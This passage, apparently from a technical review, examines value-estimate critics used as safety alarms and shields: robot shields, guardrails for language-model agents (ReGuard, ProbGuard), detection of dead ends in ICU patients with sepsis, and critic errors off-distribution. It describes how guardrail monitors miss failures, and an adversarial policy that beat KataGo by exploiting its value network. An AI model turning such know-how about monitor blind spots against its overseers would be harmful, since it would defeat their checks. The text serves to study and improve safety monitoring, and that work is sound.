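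Another response, which predates SQRL, is to hand control to a separate recovery policy. Srinivasan and colleagues describe a 2008 paper by Alexander Hans and colleagues that combined a learned safety function with a backup policy that returned an industrial plant to safe operation. *Leave No Trace* (2017) trained a robot to return to its starting position and triggered this reset when a value estimate fell below a threshold. A recovery policy can perform manoeuvres that the task policy never learned, but someone has to train it and decide when to switch back.

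The choice of response affects how early the warning has to come. Ju and colleagues compared their critic with a predictor modelled on SafeFall, a 2025 system that switches a humanoid robot to a protective way of falling. On flat ground, their critic gave warnings an average of 30 steps before a failure, compared with 12 for the SafeFall-style predictor. On rough ground, the averages were 25 and 17. SafeFall needs less warning because it only has to soften the fall, while a shield that makes small corrections has to prevent it. The accuracy figures from this comparison are hard to use because they conflict. Ju and colleagues report that their critic missed 8% to 18% of failures and gave false alarms in 6% to 7% of safe episodes, which implies an accuracy of at least 82%, but they report an accuracy of about 60%.

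### Climbing out of danger

A shield can also use the critic to search for a safer action. Ahmed and Begum (2026), in *TAIL-Safe*, do this for a robot arm that learned to pick up objects by imitating people. At each moment, a score $h$ combines how well the camera sees the object, how familiar the scene looks and how good the grasp would be. The critic predicts the worst score still to come:

$$Q(s,a) = \min\big(h(s,a),\ \gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'))\big)$$

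A negative value means that the arm will probably fail at some point. The shield checks only the sign, so discounting is less of a problem. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a score of −0.5 that is 20 steps ahead shrinks to −0.06 but stays negative. A learned critic can still get the sign of such a small number wrong. Failure here means failing the task, for example by missing a grasp, which isn't necessarily harmful.

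When the value is negative, the shield changes the action in small steps in the direction that raises the value fastest. It stops when the value is no longer negative, or halts the robot after ten attempts. This only works if the critic's output has a slope to follow. Ahmed and Begum trained another critic to classify actions as safe or unsafe. It detected unsafe actions very well, with an AUROC of 0.987, but its output was almost flat in 97% of the unsafe cases they checked, and following its slope led to safety only 7% of the time. *TAIL-Safe* avoids this problem by training the value to peak at actions from successful runs and fall off smoothly around them.

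Collecting failures with a real arm would be slow and might break things. Ahmed and Begum photographed the workspace, built a simulated copy in about 20 minutes and ran roughly 500 simulated attempts per task. About 40% of these failed. On the real robot, they moved objects by up to 5 cm and turned them by up to 30 degrees. The arm succeeded in 20% to 25% of attempts without the shield and in all 50 attempts at each of two tasks with it. Fifty successes in 50 attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 6%. The exact size of the improvement is also uncertain because one baseline, 25% of 50 attempts, would mean 12.5 successes.

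The warning came about 0.4 seconds before failure on average. The critic became unreliable beyond the tested range of positions. The simulation had predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality.

### Shields for language-model agents

Most safeguards for language models are classifiers, often called guardrails, that check text and refuse whatever looks dangerous. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Refusal to Recovery* that these suit agents poorly, because the harm may lie in an action's consequences rather than its wording, and refusing can also be dangerous. If an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle, blocking its output does not stop the car.

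Their guardrail, ReGuard, is a small Llama language model that they trained with reinforcement learning in simulators. In place of a yes-or-no failure label, it learns from a margin $\ell$, which measures the distance to failure, such as the metres to the nearest obstacle or the dollars left in a budget. The value of a situation is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the agent does its best to stay safe from now on:

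$$V(z) = \max_{\pi}\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the real state of the world, and $z$ is the agent's internal representation of it, derived from text. If the value is negative, no policy can avoid failure. The network scores each possible action in the same way. The shield allows an action if its score is positive and otherwise replaces it with the highest-scoring action. One training run therefore produces both the alarm and the recovery policy. ReGuard doesn't need access to the agent's weights, and a single copy shielded three Llama models.

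SQRL estimates how risky an action is if the agent then continues its task with the shield still in place. ReGuard estimates whether the best possible recovery could still prevent a failure after the action. ReGuard's approach leaves the agent as much freedom as possible, but the shield may step in only at the last moment, when an error in the critic is hardest to correct.

Discounting causes errors here as well. ReGuard's training equation mixes the present margin into the value:

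$$Q(z,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s') + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(s'),\ \max_{a'} Q(z',a')\Big\}$$

Suppose a car's margin is 1 until an unavoidable crash, when it drops to −0.5. With the paper's $\gamma$ of 0.99, even the exact solution is positive when the crash is more than about 40 steps away.

An online shopping test shows why looking ahead matters. A cart held seven items worth \$469.89, and the agent could remove five of them before checkout to meet a \$50 budget. Without the guardrail, a Llama agent removed items costing \$68.50, \$23.95 and \$14.47. The third removal made failure certain, because the two cheapest items left cost \$50.99 together. A check of the current total would not have flagged that step in particular, because the cart was hundreds of dollars over budget both before and after it. The agent ended up at \$118.98, while ReGuard finished at \$40.94 from the same starting cart.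 Pandya and colleagues report that ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, but so did GPT-4o without special training. The untrained Llama models succeeded with four or five.

In the driving test, a simulated car moved at constant speed past two obstacles, and the model chose the steering from a written description of the scene. When the guardrails controlled all the steering, ReGuard reached the goal in 77% of runs and failed in 19%. A filter that knew the exact positions reached the goal in 85%. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did best among five general-purpose models without special training, reaching the goal in 40% of runs, though current models are far more capable.

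Despite these results, ReGuard flagged only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery policy went on to fail, though it wrongly flagged only about 1% of safe actions. Pandya and colleagues explain that it missed so many failures because it overestimates how well its recovery policy can rescue the car.

Pandya and colleagues also trained a version of LlamaGuard, a widely used guardrail, to predict whether the very next step would be a failure and, if so, to stop. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping ended the simulation, and the car reached its goal no more often than without a guardrail. They then added a recovery policy that could reach the goal in 82% of runs when it drove the whole way. This did not help much, because the guardrail looked only one step ahead and often predicted a failure too late for the car to recover.

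In the last test, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver, played by another Llama model. Failures fell from 55% to 25% with an ordinary driver, but only from 68% to 57% with one who ignored advice unless it sounded urgent. ReGuard intervened in 62% and 72% of steps respectively. Its prompt already contained the correct steering direction, so the test measured only how well it could persuade the driver.

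### Counting instead of training a critic

ProbGuard estimates risk without a neural critic. It describes each state as a list of yes-or-no facts and counts how often one list follows another. In its household example, the recorded runs contain 184 steps that start with the stove off and the agent in the kitchen. The stove is on at the next step in 31 of them, so the estimated probability of that change is 17%. The probabilities of all such changes form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the present one. Equations like those for the corridor then give the chance of never reaching an unsafe state. They use no discounting, so a distant failure counts as much as a near one.

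People can inspect such a model, but someone has to choose the facts it uses. Its probabilities also come from recorded runs of an agent without a monitor, so they suit an alarm, which should predict what happens if nobody steps in. But they can make a shield too cautious, as in the corridor.

Wang and Wei's team tested ProbGuard on a household agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model. When the probability of staying safe fell below a threshold, ProbGuard either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt.

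| Response | Threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented nearly all unsafe behaviour, but the agent also completed less than a fifth as many tasks as before. Warning the agent instead preserved most of the completed tasks and still cut unsafe runs by about two-thirds, but this works only if the agent acts on the warning.

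In the driving tests, at the threshold that gave the longest warning, ProbGuard also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At the threshold with no false alarms, the median warning across seven scenarios was 6.22 seconds, and the shortest was 0.01 seconds.

### Which guarantees survive a wrong critic

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that SQRL keeps the discounted probability of failure below the threshold throughout fine-tuning. The proof assumes that the critic is exact and that pre-training covered every state and action that comes up later. It also assumes that every safe state can lead to another safe state, which rules out dead ends, and that any action that can lead straight to failure does so with a probability above the threshold, which rules out the robot with a 4% risk at every step. Srinivasan and colleagues say that they did not make these assumptions in their experiments.

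A weaker version of the result would still hold if the critic's error had a known bound. If its score is never wrong by more than 0.05, a threshold of 0.1 keeps the true discounted risk below 0.15, as long as some action always passes. But nobody has such a bound for a neural network in situations unlike its training data, and making critics more cautious in those situations is a separate problem.

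Methods from control theory can prove a shield safe without trial and error, but they need an accurate model of how the machine moves. Ju and colleagues tested what happens when the model is wrong. One version of their shield used the simulator's standard physics to predict the next state. On rough ground with strong pushes, it sometimes predicted a sharp drop in safety when the real score barely moved, and corrected actions that needed no correction. Another version, which learned the effects of actions from experience, coped better with pushes but worse when the robot's own movements were very noisy.

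*TAIL-Safe* limits how steeply the critic's value can change as the action changes, and it makes each correction a fixed size. Together, these prevent sudden jerks however wrong the critic is, but they don't ensure that a higher value means a safer action. Ahmed and Begum therefore describe their safe set as empirical.

ProbGuard's guarantee is that, with enough recorded runs, the estimated probability of staying safe is within a chosen distance of the true one, at a chosen confidence level. For an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, the household agent would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs, depending on the task. For driving, a narrower guarantee would need 185 to 1,016 runs. Wang and Wei's team used 30 runs per task or scenario, so the guarantee does not apply to their results. The guarantee also assumes that the chosen facts capture everything about the past that affects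 the future. If they leave out whether there is oil in the pan, more runs won't correct the estimate.

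## Can value estimates reveal a point of no return?

An alarm can prevent harm only while some action would still help. SQRL's proof avoids this problem by assuming that every safe state can lead to another safe one, but nobody can assume that about a critically ill patient. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) used value functions to look for the point after which no treatment could save an intensive care patient.

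### Dead ends and rescue states

A dead end is a state from which the bad outcome is certain, whatever anyone does next. In a hospital, a patient at a dead end will die whatever treatments they receive, though perhaps not for hours or days. A rescue state is one from which recovery is certain if doctors choose the right treatment at every step. Unlike a dead end, which is permanent, a rescue state can be lost through a wrong treatment. Many patients are in neither state, because good care improves their chances but can't guarantee recovery.

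Fatemi and colleagues illustrate this with Life-Gate, a grid in which an agent tries to reach a life gate and avoid death gates. In some squares, a drift pushes the agent right in 40% of steps, whatever action it chooses. In the yellow squares, its actions have no effect. At each step it moves one square towards a death gate with a probability of 70% and otherwise stays put, so every yellow square is a dead end. The agent observes only its coordinates, and it can keep choosing actions for many steps after they can no longer affect the outcome.

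### One value for death and one for recovery

Fatemi and colleagues set up two separate learning problems. In the D problem, the reward is −1 when the patient dies and 0 otherwise. In the R problem, it is +1 when the patient recovers and 0 otherwise. Neither problem uses discounting, and, like ReGuard's values, both assume the best possible treatment after the current one.

Every stay in the D problem ends with a total reward of −1 or 0, so the average total is minus the probability of death. The best treatments bring that average as close to 0 as possible. It follows that $-Q_D^*(s,a)$ is the lowest probability of death that anyone could achieve after giving treatment $a$ in state $s$. This probability has three parts:

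$$-Q_D^*(s,a) = F_D(s,a) + P_D(s,a) + M_D(s,a)$$

$F_D$ is the chance that the patient dies at the next step, and $P_D$ is the chance that the patient enters a dead end. $M_D$ is the chance that the patient avoids both for now but dies later despite the best care. Suppose a treatment kills 10% of patients at once, sends 30% into a dead end and leaves 60% in a state where a quarter die even with the best care. The lowest achievable probability of death is 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.55, so $Q_D^*$ is −0.55. A state is a dead end exactly when $Q_D^*$ is −1 for every treatment.

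$Q_R^*$ is the highest achievable probability of recovery. If every stay ends in death or recovery, it equals $1 + Q_D^*$ and adds no information beyond $Q_D^*$. But learned values contain errors, so Fatemi and colleagues use the R value to check the D value.

In Life-Gate, the agent learned D values close to −1 and R values close to 0 in the yellow squares, which are dead ends. Thresholds of −0.7 and 0.7 separated most dead ends from other squares, with a few mistakes because training stopped early. A D threshold of −0.2 would be more useful because it would warn the agent before it reached the yellow squares, while it could still avoid them.

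### A cap on risky treatments

The same values can limit how often a policy chooses a dangerous treatment. Fatemi and colleagues call a policy secure if it chooses a treatment with probability at most $1-\lambda$ whenever that treatment has a probability of at least $\lambda$ of leading to death or a dead end at the next step. If a treatment has an 80% chance of doing so, a secure policy chooses it at most 20% of the time.

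Nobody can compute $P_D$ and $F_D$ directly without already knowing where the dead ends are. But it is enough to keep the probability of choosing each treatment at or below $1 + Q_D^*$, because $M_D$ is never negative:

$$\pi(a|s) \le 1 + Q_D^*(s,a) = 1 - F_D - P_D - M_D \le 1 - (F_D + P_D) \le 1 - \lambda$$

In the example above, the definition would allow the treatment 60% of the time, and the stricter rule allows it 45% of the time.

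This is a weak kind of safety. The rule lets a doctor choose, almost half of the time, a treatment that kills more than half of patients, even if a much safer one is available. In the worst states, the rule is impossible to follow. If there are only two treatments and each carries a 60% risk of death, the rule allows each one at most 40% of the time, so the doctor has no permitted treatment for the other 20%. For real patients, Fatemi and colleagues used the values to raise flags instead.

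### Flags for patients with sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Fatemi and colleagues studied 19,611 adults with sepsis in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records from one Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Of these patients, 1,881 died. Each patient's history consisted of 44 variables averaged over four-hour steps, which one neural network condensed into a state. Two more networks learned the D and R values of 25 treatments, which combine five dose levels of intravenous fluid with five of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The results come from a held-out 20% of patients, of whom 2,660 survived and 282 died.

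A patient's state gets a red flag when its D value falls below −0.25 and its R value falls below 0.75, and a yellow flag when they fall below −0.15 and 0.85. Fatemi and colleagues judged a state by its median value across the 25 treatments, because the highest value may be an extreme error caused by a lack of data. The table shows the share of patients with each flag at times counted back from the end of the record.

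| Hours before the end | Died: red | Died: yellow | Survived: red | Survived: yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 2.7% | 9.7% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 24 | 10.6% | 13.4% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| 8 | 17.8% | 15.6% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 4 | 22.0% | 17.6% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Red flags were very rare among survivors. If the mix of patients at 24 hours was the same as in the whole test set, about 90% of patients with a red flag at that point later died. But most patients who died had no red flag even four hours before the end. The 2.7% at 48 hours is at most seven patients. The networks also scored the treatments doctors gave. At 24 hours, 12.2% of treatments given to patients who later died had a red flag, compared with 0.6% of those given to survivors.

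Fatemi and colleagues then aligned the records of 151 patients by the time of each patient's first flag of either colour. Values had begun to fall 4 to 8 hours earlier, at about the time doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors. After the flag, the values of survivors went on improving, while those of patients who died soon collapsed. Part of this pattern is inevitable, because a flag is raised when the value falls below a threshold. Vital signs and a standard score for organ failure worsened at around the same time, which suggests that the patients really were deteriorating but also means that an attentive doctor may already have known.

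### A red flag is not a dead end

A dead end has, by definition, a D value of −1 for every treatment, but a red flag requires a value below −0.25 for only 13 of the 25 treatments. Taken literally, a red flag means that the chance of death is above 25% after about half of the treatments, and the others may be safer. The values may not match real death rates, however, because Fatemi and colleagues gave the networks extra examples of patients' final moments before death. They prove that some threshold separates dead ends from all other states, but that threshold may be very close to −1.

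A lasting red flag is a strong sign of danger. About a third of the patients who died kept a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors. A first flag of either colour is a much weaker sign, and 77 of the 151 patients in the analysis of first flags survived. Nobody survives a true dead end, but some patients with lasting red flags did survive, and Fatemi and colleagues warn against treating red flags as exact dead ends.

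The flag rates are probably optimistic too. Fatemi and colleagues chose the thresholds from histograms of the test patients' values, so the test set was not fully held out. They also did not test the method on records from another hospital.

### Catching more deaths with a more cautious estimate

In *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi (2023) tried to miss fewer deaths. Their networks learn the whole distribution of possible outcomes instead of only the average, and the flag depends on the average of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of those outcomes. They also added a training penalty that lowers the estimated values of treatments missing from the data, because overestimated values hide dead ends.

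They tested both methods on 6,188 patients in MIMIC-IV, which contains later records from the same hospital. The original method had an AUROC of 0.66, and the new one had 0.79. Adding only the penalty to the original method raised its AUROC to 0.77. In the next table, the original method uses its yellow thresholds, and a patient counts as flagged if they were flagged at any time during the recorded stay. The PPVs are calculated from the 167 deaths and 1,070 survivors in the test set.

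| Method | Deaths never flagged | Survivors flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59% | 11% | 37% |
| New, $\alpha = 1$ | 42% | 16% | 36% |
| New, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 23% | 34% | 26% |
| New, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 9% | 70% | 17% |

The original method flagged 11% of survivors here, far more than the 1% to 2% in the earlier table. The two results use different data and different ways of counting. A false-alarm rate at one moment understates how many patients have a false alarm at some point during their stay.

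At $\alpha = 0.1$ the new method catches nearly every death, but its PPV of 17% is barely above the 13.5% of patients who died. The arithmetic explains why. Each stay ends in −1 or 0, so if the probability of death is $p$, the average of the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes is

$$-\min(1,\ p/\alpha).$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, any patient with at least a 10% chance of death gets the worst possible value of −1, the same as a patient in a true dead end. The flag threshold of −0.5 corresponds to a 5% chance of death. If the estimates were exact, lowering $\alpha$ would therefore have the same effect as loosening the threshold. Killian and colleagues report warnings about 10 hours earlier on average, but the method also flagged survivors earlier by a similar margin, so much of the extra warning time probably comes from flagging patients more readily. The higher AUROC is better evidence of progress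 because it doesn't depend on a single threshold.

### Unavoidable, or unavoidable with the usual care?

Suppose 100 patients reach the same recorded state, all receive the same treatment, and all die. The state may be a dead end, or a different treatment that nobody tried might have saved 90 of them. The records would be identical in both cases, so they show that these patients died under the treatment they received, but not whether their deaths were avoidable.

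*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes how confusing the two can hurt patients. One pneumonia model gave people with asthma a low risk of death because hospitals had usually treated them intensively. A doctor who sent them home because of that estimate would have removed the care that kept them alive. In another example, a model puts a woman's risk of cardiovascular disease at 11% if she takes blood pressure medication and 8% if she doesn't. The drug is unlikely to be what raises her risk. Doctors tend to prescribe it to people with a history of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out.

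The D value is meant to reveal a point of no return, because it assumes the best possible care from the next step on. But the networks learn the effect of each treatment from the same kind of records. Fatemi and colleagues found that the treatments doctors gave around the first flag scored well below the five best of the 25 options, and suggest that better ones were available. However, doctors give high doses of vasopressors to patients whose circulation is failing. If a doctor chose a high dose because of something the 44 variables do not capture, the drug will look more dangerous than it is.

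Fatemi and colleagues reply that survivors and non-survivors were not inherently different, because they had similar values and organ-failure scores before the first flag. But the groups could still have differed in ways those scores don't measure. Rhee, Jones and colleagues (2019), in *Prevalence, Underlying Causes, and Preventability of Sepsis-Associated Mortality*, reviewed the records of 300 patients with sepsis who died or went into hospice care at six other US hospitals. On admission, 40% already had a condition serious enough to qualify for hospice care, most often end-stage cancer. The 44 variables do not include a cancer diagnosis.

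Chance adds to the difficulty, because a robust patient may survive poor care and a very sick one may die despite the best care (*medR*, 2026). Averaging over many patients removes this noise, but Fatemi and colleagues had only 1,509 deaths to train on, spread over many states and treatments.

### Treatments that nobody tried

Showing that a state is a dead end requires knowing that every treatment fails. In *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026) show how far records fall short of this. They studied ICU-Sepsis, a simulated environment with 713 patient states and 25 treatments that other researchers had built from MIMIC-III hospital records. Only 2,238 of the 17,825 state-treatment pairs, or about three treatments per state, appear in the records often enough to estimate what happens next.

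The designers of the environment had to assume how untried treatments would work. If an untried treatment works like the average of the tried ones, choosing treatments at random leads to 78% survival, about the same as the doctors achieve. If every untried treatment is fatal, random choice leads to less than 1% survival, and survival under the doctors' own policy drops to 42% because they sometimes give rare treatments too. The records are compatible with both assumptions. Alif and colleagues found that the records alone could settle only 6.6% of comparisons between policies that involve rare treatments.

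If we assume that untried treatments are no better than the usual ones, the share of comparisons we can settle rises to 46%. This assumption is often plausible, since doctors tend to have reasons for avoiding a treatment. But half of the conclusions that depend on it fail if the untried treatments have just 9% of their largest possible benefit. Claiming that a patient is beyond saving requires a similar assumption for about 22 treatments in a typical state.

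The list of 25 is incomplete. Rhee and colleagues found shortcomings in the care of 68 of their 300 patients. The most common were late antibiotics and delays in removing the source of the infection, for example by draining it. The D network evaluates only doses of fluid and vasopressors, so even exact values could not reveal that an antibiotic would have saved someone.

### Deaths that follow a decision

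Some patients die when they do because someone decided to stop treatment. *Simplified Acute Physiology Score II as Predictor of Mortality* cites a French study in which doctors had withheld or withdrawn treatment from 52% of the patients who died in intensive care. Fatemi and colleagues count such cases as deaths. They end each record at the last entry before an imminent death, which may be when staff disconnect life support. They present clinical notes from three patients as confirmation that dead ends exist. In all three, the staff or family discussed moving to comfort care, and two of the notes end with a decision to do so. The notes show that people at the bedside thought the patient was beyond saving, and a network trained on such records partly learns to predict that judgement.

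Using the flags could make this worse. If doctors withdrew treatment because of a red flag, the patient would die and the flag would seem correct, even if treatment could have worked. Later networks would then learn from that death. Fatemi and colleagues insist that nobody should use their method on its own to deny a patient treatment.

Human reviewers give a very different picture of when patients are beyond saving. Rhee and colleagues judged that better hospital care could not have prevented 88% of the 300 deaths and might have prevented the other 12%. If that also held in Boston, a good detector of dead ends should have flagged many patients soon after they arrived. Yet 89% of the patients who died had no flag of either colour in their first eight hours. Fatemi and colleagues take this as a sign that patients did not necessarily start out beyond rescue, but the networks may have missed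 many hopeless cases because they lacked information about illnesses such as cancer. The reviewers' judgments are also an imperfect standard, because the reviewers knew that each patient had died, and *Sepsis and underlying comorbidities in intensive care unit patients* describes the preventability of such deaths as still under debate.

An engineer can settle such a question for a simulated robot by returning to the same state and trying other actions, but nobody can do that with a patient. Van Geloven and colleagues note that randomised trials can show what would happen under a different treatment, because patients are assigned to treatments at random, but that trials are usually small and exclude many patients. Researchers can also try to imitate a trial with existing records. *ICare-DT* (2026), a model that forecasts the course of intensive care patients, does not yet have a part that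 learns how patients respond to treatment. Its developers plan to add one and to check whether it can recover artificial effects planted in the data before they compare it with real treatment decisions.

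## Do value estimates stay accurate in unfamiliar situations?

The hospital networks had to score treatments that doctors had almost never given. Every critic faces a similar problem, because a neural network outputs a number for any situation, however little it resembles the training data. An agent is also more likely to get into trouble in these off-distribution situations, so a warning based on value estimates has to work there. But critics make their largest errors in these situations, and those errors often prevent an alarm.

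### How optimistic errors arise and spread

No data set contains every action in every state, so a critic has to extrapolate. Extrapolation alone might make its estimates noisy without making them too high on average, but choosing the actions with the highest estimates introduces an upward bias.

Suppose an agent has four possible actions, each with a true value of 0.5, and each estimate is 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal probability. The estimates are right on average. But many critics value a state by its best-looking action, and the highest of the four estimates is 0.6 unless all four happen to be too low, which has a probability of 1 in 16. The average value of the state is therefore

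$$\tfrac{15}{16}\times 0.6 + \tfrac{1}{16}\times 0.4 = 0.5875.$$

Unfamiliar actions make overestimation worse because their estimates have larger errors. For example, say four actions are each worth 0.5. If the estimates for three familiar actions are exact and the estimate for the unfamiliar one is equally likely to be 0.4 too high or 0.4 too low, the highest estimate is 0.9 half the time and 0.5 otherwise, or 0.7 on average. The agent picks the unfamiliar action exactly when its estimate is too high.

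TD learning then passes the error on, because the target for one state includes the highest estimate in the next:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

Without discounting, if the agent has five decisions left, each with four actions and errors of 0.1 as above, the overestimate grows by 0.0875 per decision, so a true value of 0.5 becomes an estimate of about 0.94. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and Zhang, 2026) describes the same accumulation in critics that learn from a fixed data set.

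*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) points out that an agent that learns by acting can correct errors in its value estimates when they lead to bad results, but a critic that learns only from recorded data can't correct them this way.

### Which errors keep an alarm quiet

An alarm sounds when a task critic's value estimate is low or a failure critic's risk estimate is high, so overestimating the value or underestimating the risk silences it. Errors in the other direction cause false alarms. These can be expensive, but operators notice them and can complain, whereas nobody notices a missing alarm until the harm happens.

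Choosing between actions can also bias a failure critic's estimates, because checking more candidates makes it more likely that the agent will get one whose risk the critic has underestimated. Suppose a shield blocks actions with an estimated risk above 10%. Every candidate action has a true risk of 20%, and each estimate is equally likely to be 15 percentage points too high or too low. If the shield checks one candidate, it wrongly lets it through half the time. If it draws four candidates and keeps any that pass, as SQRL does, at least one passes 94% of the time.

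### A Go program that was 99% sure of winning

The board game Go provides an extreme case. KataGo, an open-source program that plays Go far better than any human, has a network that estimates its probability of winning from each position. This network is a task critic, and KataGo learned the estimates by playing against itself. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo.

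The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo running with enough search to be stronger than the best humans.

In a typical lost game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99% for most of the game, then collapsed, often just one move before the attacker captured KataGo's ring of stones. An alarm set to sound below 50% would probably have sounded too late to save the stones. In some games, the estimate swung wildly before settling on a loss. The attacker's estimates were less confident and changed much more slowly. It had trained on games against KataGo, so these positions were common in its critic's training.

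KataGo's value estimates in the decisive positions became more accurate when it searched further ahead, but the attacker still won 72% of 50 games against a version that examined ten million positions per move. A search that large takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer.

These games show how wrong a very good critic can be, but not how often it is that wrong, because Wang and colleagues deliberately searched for its weaknesses. As far as they know, nobody had exploited the weakness they found in the years that players had been using KataGo. But even without an attacker, training can find errors in the value estimates an alarm relies on, because it pushes many agents towards whatever their critic overvalues.

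KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions with such rings. The original attacker soon won almost no games, and in one test it won none of 50. After the attacker was trained further, it won 47% of games against the same network. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested this defence on newer networks, along with two other defences. The table shows how often newly trained attackers won when the defended program used 65,536 search steps per move.

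| Defence | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Practice from hand-picked positions (May 2024 network) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | 42% |
| A different type of network, a vision transformer | 78% |

All three attackers still used rings, but the defences made attacks harder. One new attacker won 81% of games against the program with nine rounds of training when that program searched little, but only 4% when it searched eight times as much. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. However, each defence mostly corrected the critic near the examples it had seen, even though the new rings look much like the old ones to a human.

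### Critics that overstate the risk

If a critic is going to be wrong, a designer can try to make it wrong in the safer direction. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, train a failure critic to overestimate the probability of failure by minimising

$$\alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q(s,a) - y)^2\big].$$

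The last term is the ordinary loss that fits the critic to its TD target $y$. The first term makes the critic more cautious by lowering the risk scores of actions in the recorded data $D$ and raising those of actions the current policy $\pi$ would choose. The two effects cancel out for actions common in both. The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of this adjustment.

If the critic could fit every action separately, the solution for a fixed target would be

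$$Q(s,a) = y + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\beta(a|s)} - 1\right),$$

where $\beta(a|s)$ is the share of the data in state $s$ in which the agent took action $a$. Suppose a car braked in 90% of the recorded cases and swerved in 10%, and the new policy does each half the time. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the estimated risk of swerving rises by 20 percentage points and that of braking falls by about 2. The critic therefore overstates the risk of what the policy does on average, but not of every action.

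Both parts of the first term use states from the recorded data. The method therefore adds caution about unfamiliar actions in familiar states, but it doesn't directly raise the estimated risk of unfamiliar states. If a car has never driven on ice, its conservative critic may still rate driving on ice as safe.

In five simulated robot tasks, this method reduced failures during training by up to 50% compared with earlier safe-learning methods, with similar or better task rewards. Stricter limits on failure slowed learning. Even with a limit of zero, robots failed quite often early on because the critic had not yet learned to recognize failure. Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove an upper bound on the failure probability after each policy update, but one of its terms is divided by $(1-\gamma)^2$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, this multiplies the term by 10,000, so unless the policy changes very slowly,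 the bound can easily exceed 1 and guarantee nothing.

If a critic is too cautious and raises its risk estimates everywhere, an alarm based on it sounds all the time and a learning agent gets little guidance about where the danger lies. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2026) therefore varies the amount of caution. Its Uncertain Safety Critic (USC) estimates how well its training data cover each state and action, and adds more caution where coverage is poor. It doubles the weight on this caution if the predicted cost is also above average. It then moves its least certain estimates towards its more certain estimates for similar cases.

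The paper's main result is that safety violations fell by about 40%. The next table shows where this reduction comes from by listing the average safety cost per episode, which the designer wants to keep below the limit.

| Task | Limit | No safety critic | Conservative critic | USC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 1.0 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 5.0 | 5.36 | 5.28 | 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 5.0 | 9.50 | 5.57 | 6.01 |
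| CarButton2 | 5.0 | 10.30 | 6.49 | 6.32 |
| FetchReach | 5.0 | 8.19 | 3.91 | 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 | 21.82 | 2.71 | 0.20 |

The 40% is the approximate reduction in the two button-pressing tasks compared with an agent with no safety critic. Compared with the ordinary conservative critic, USC reduced cost by 3% to 7% in three tasks and by more in two, but increased it by 8% in CarButton1. Its average cost still exceeded the limit in four of the six tasks. In the button tasks, its main advantage over the conservative critic was about 16% to 19% more reward.

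USC also has a weakness as a source of warnings, because it gives extra weight to situations that the critic already rates as unsafe. A hazard that the critic wrongly rates as harmless gets less weight. Adjusting uncertain estimates towards those of similar cases could also hide a small hazard surrounded by safe states.

### Disagreement between critics

A designer can also train several critics, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement between them as a sign of unfamiliarity. Zhang and colleagues use two critics and subtract a multiple of half their difference from their average:

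$$Q_{\text{LB}} = \frac{Q_1 + Q_2}{2} - \beta\,\frac{|Q_1 - Q_2|}{2}$$

They set $\beta$ to 1, so the result equals the lower estimate. If one critic estimates 0.9 and the other 0.5, the cautious value is 0.5. For a failure critic, the cautious value would be the higher risk estimate.

More critics need more computing power, and some methods use 10 to 50. Caution based on disagreement can also greatly reduce performance if a designer sets its strength badly. Upadhyay tested different strengths on simulated robots, in one training run each. Increasing the strength from 0 to 1 lowered a walking robot's score from 82.5 to 77.4 and a hopping robot's score from 58.1 to 13.7.

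A more basic limitation is that critics can agree and all be wrong. Networks that learned from the same data may extrapolate in the same way. The Go results suggest that even different networks can share a weakness. The attack on KataGo, without any adaptation, also won 6% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which other teams built. The vision transformer lost 2.5% of its games to the same attacker, although it had a different design and had learned only from its own games.

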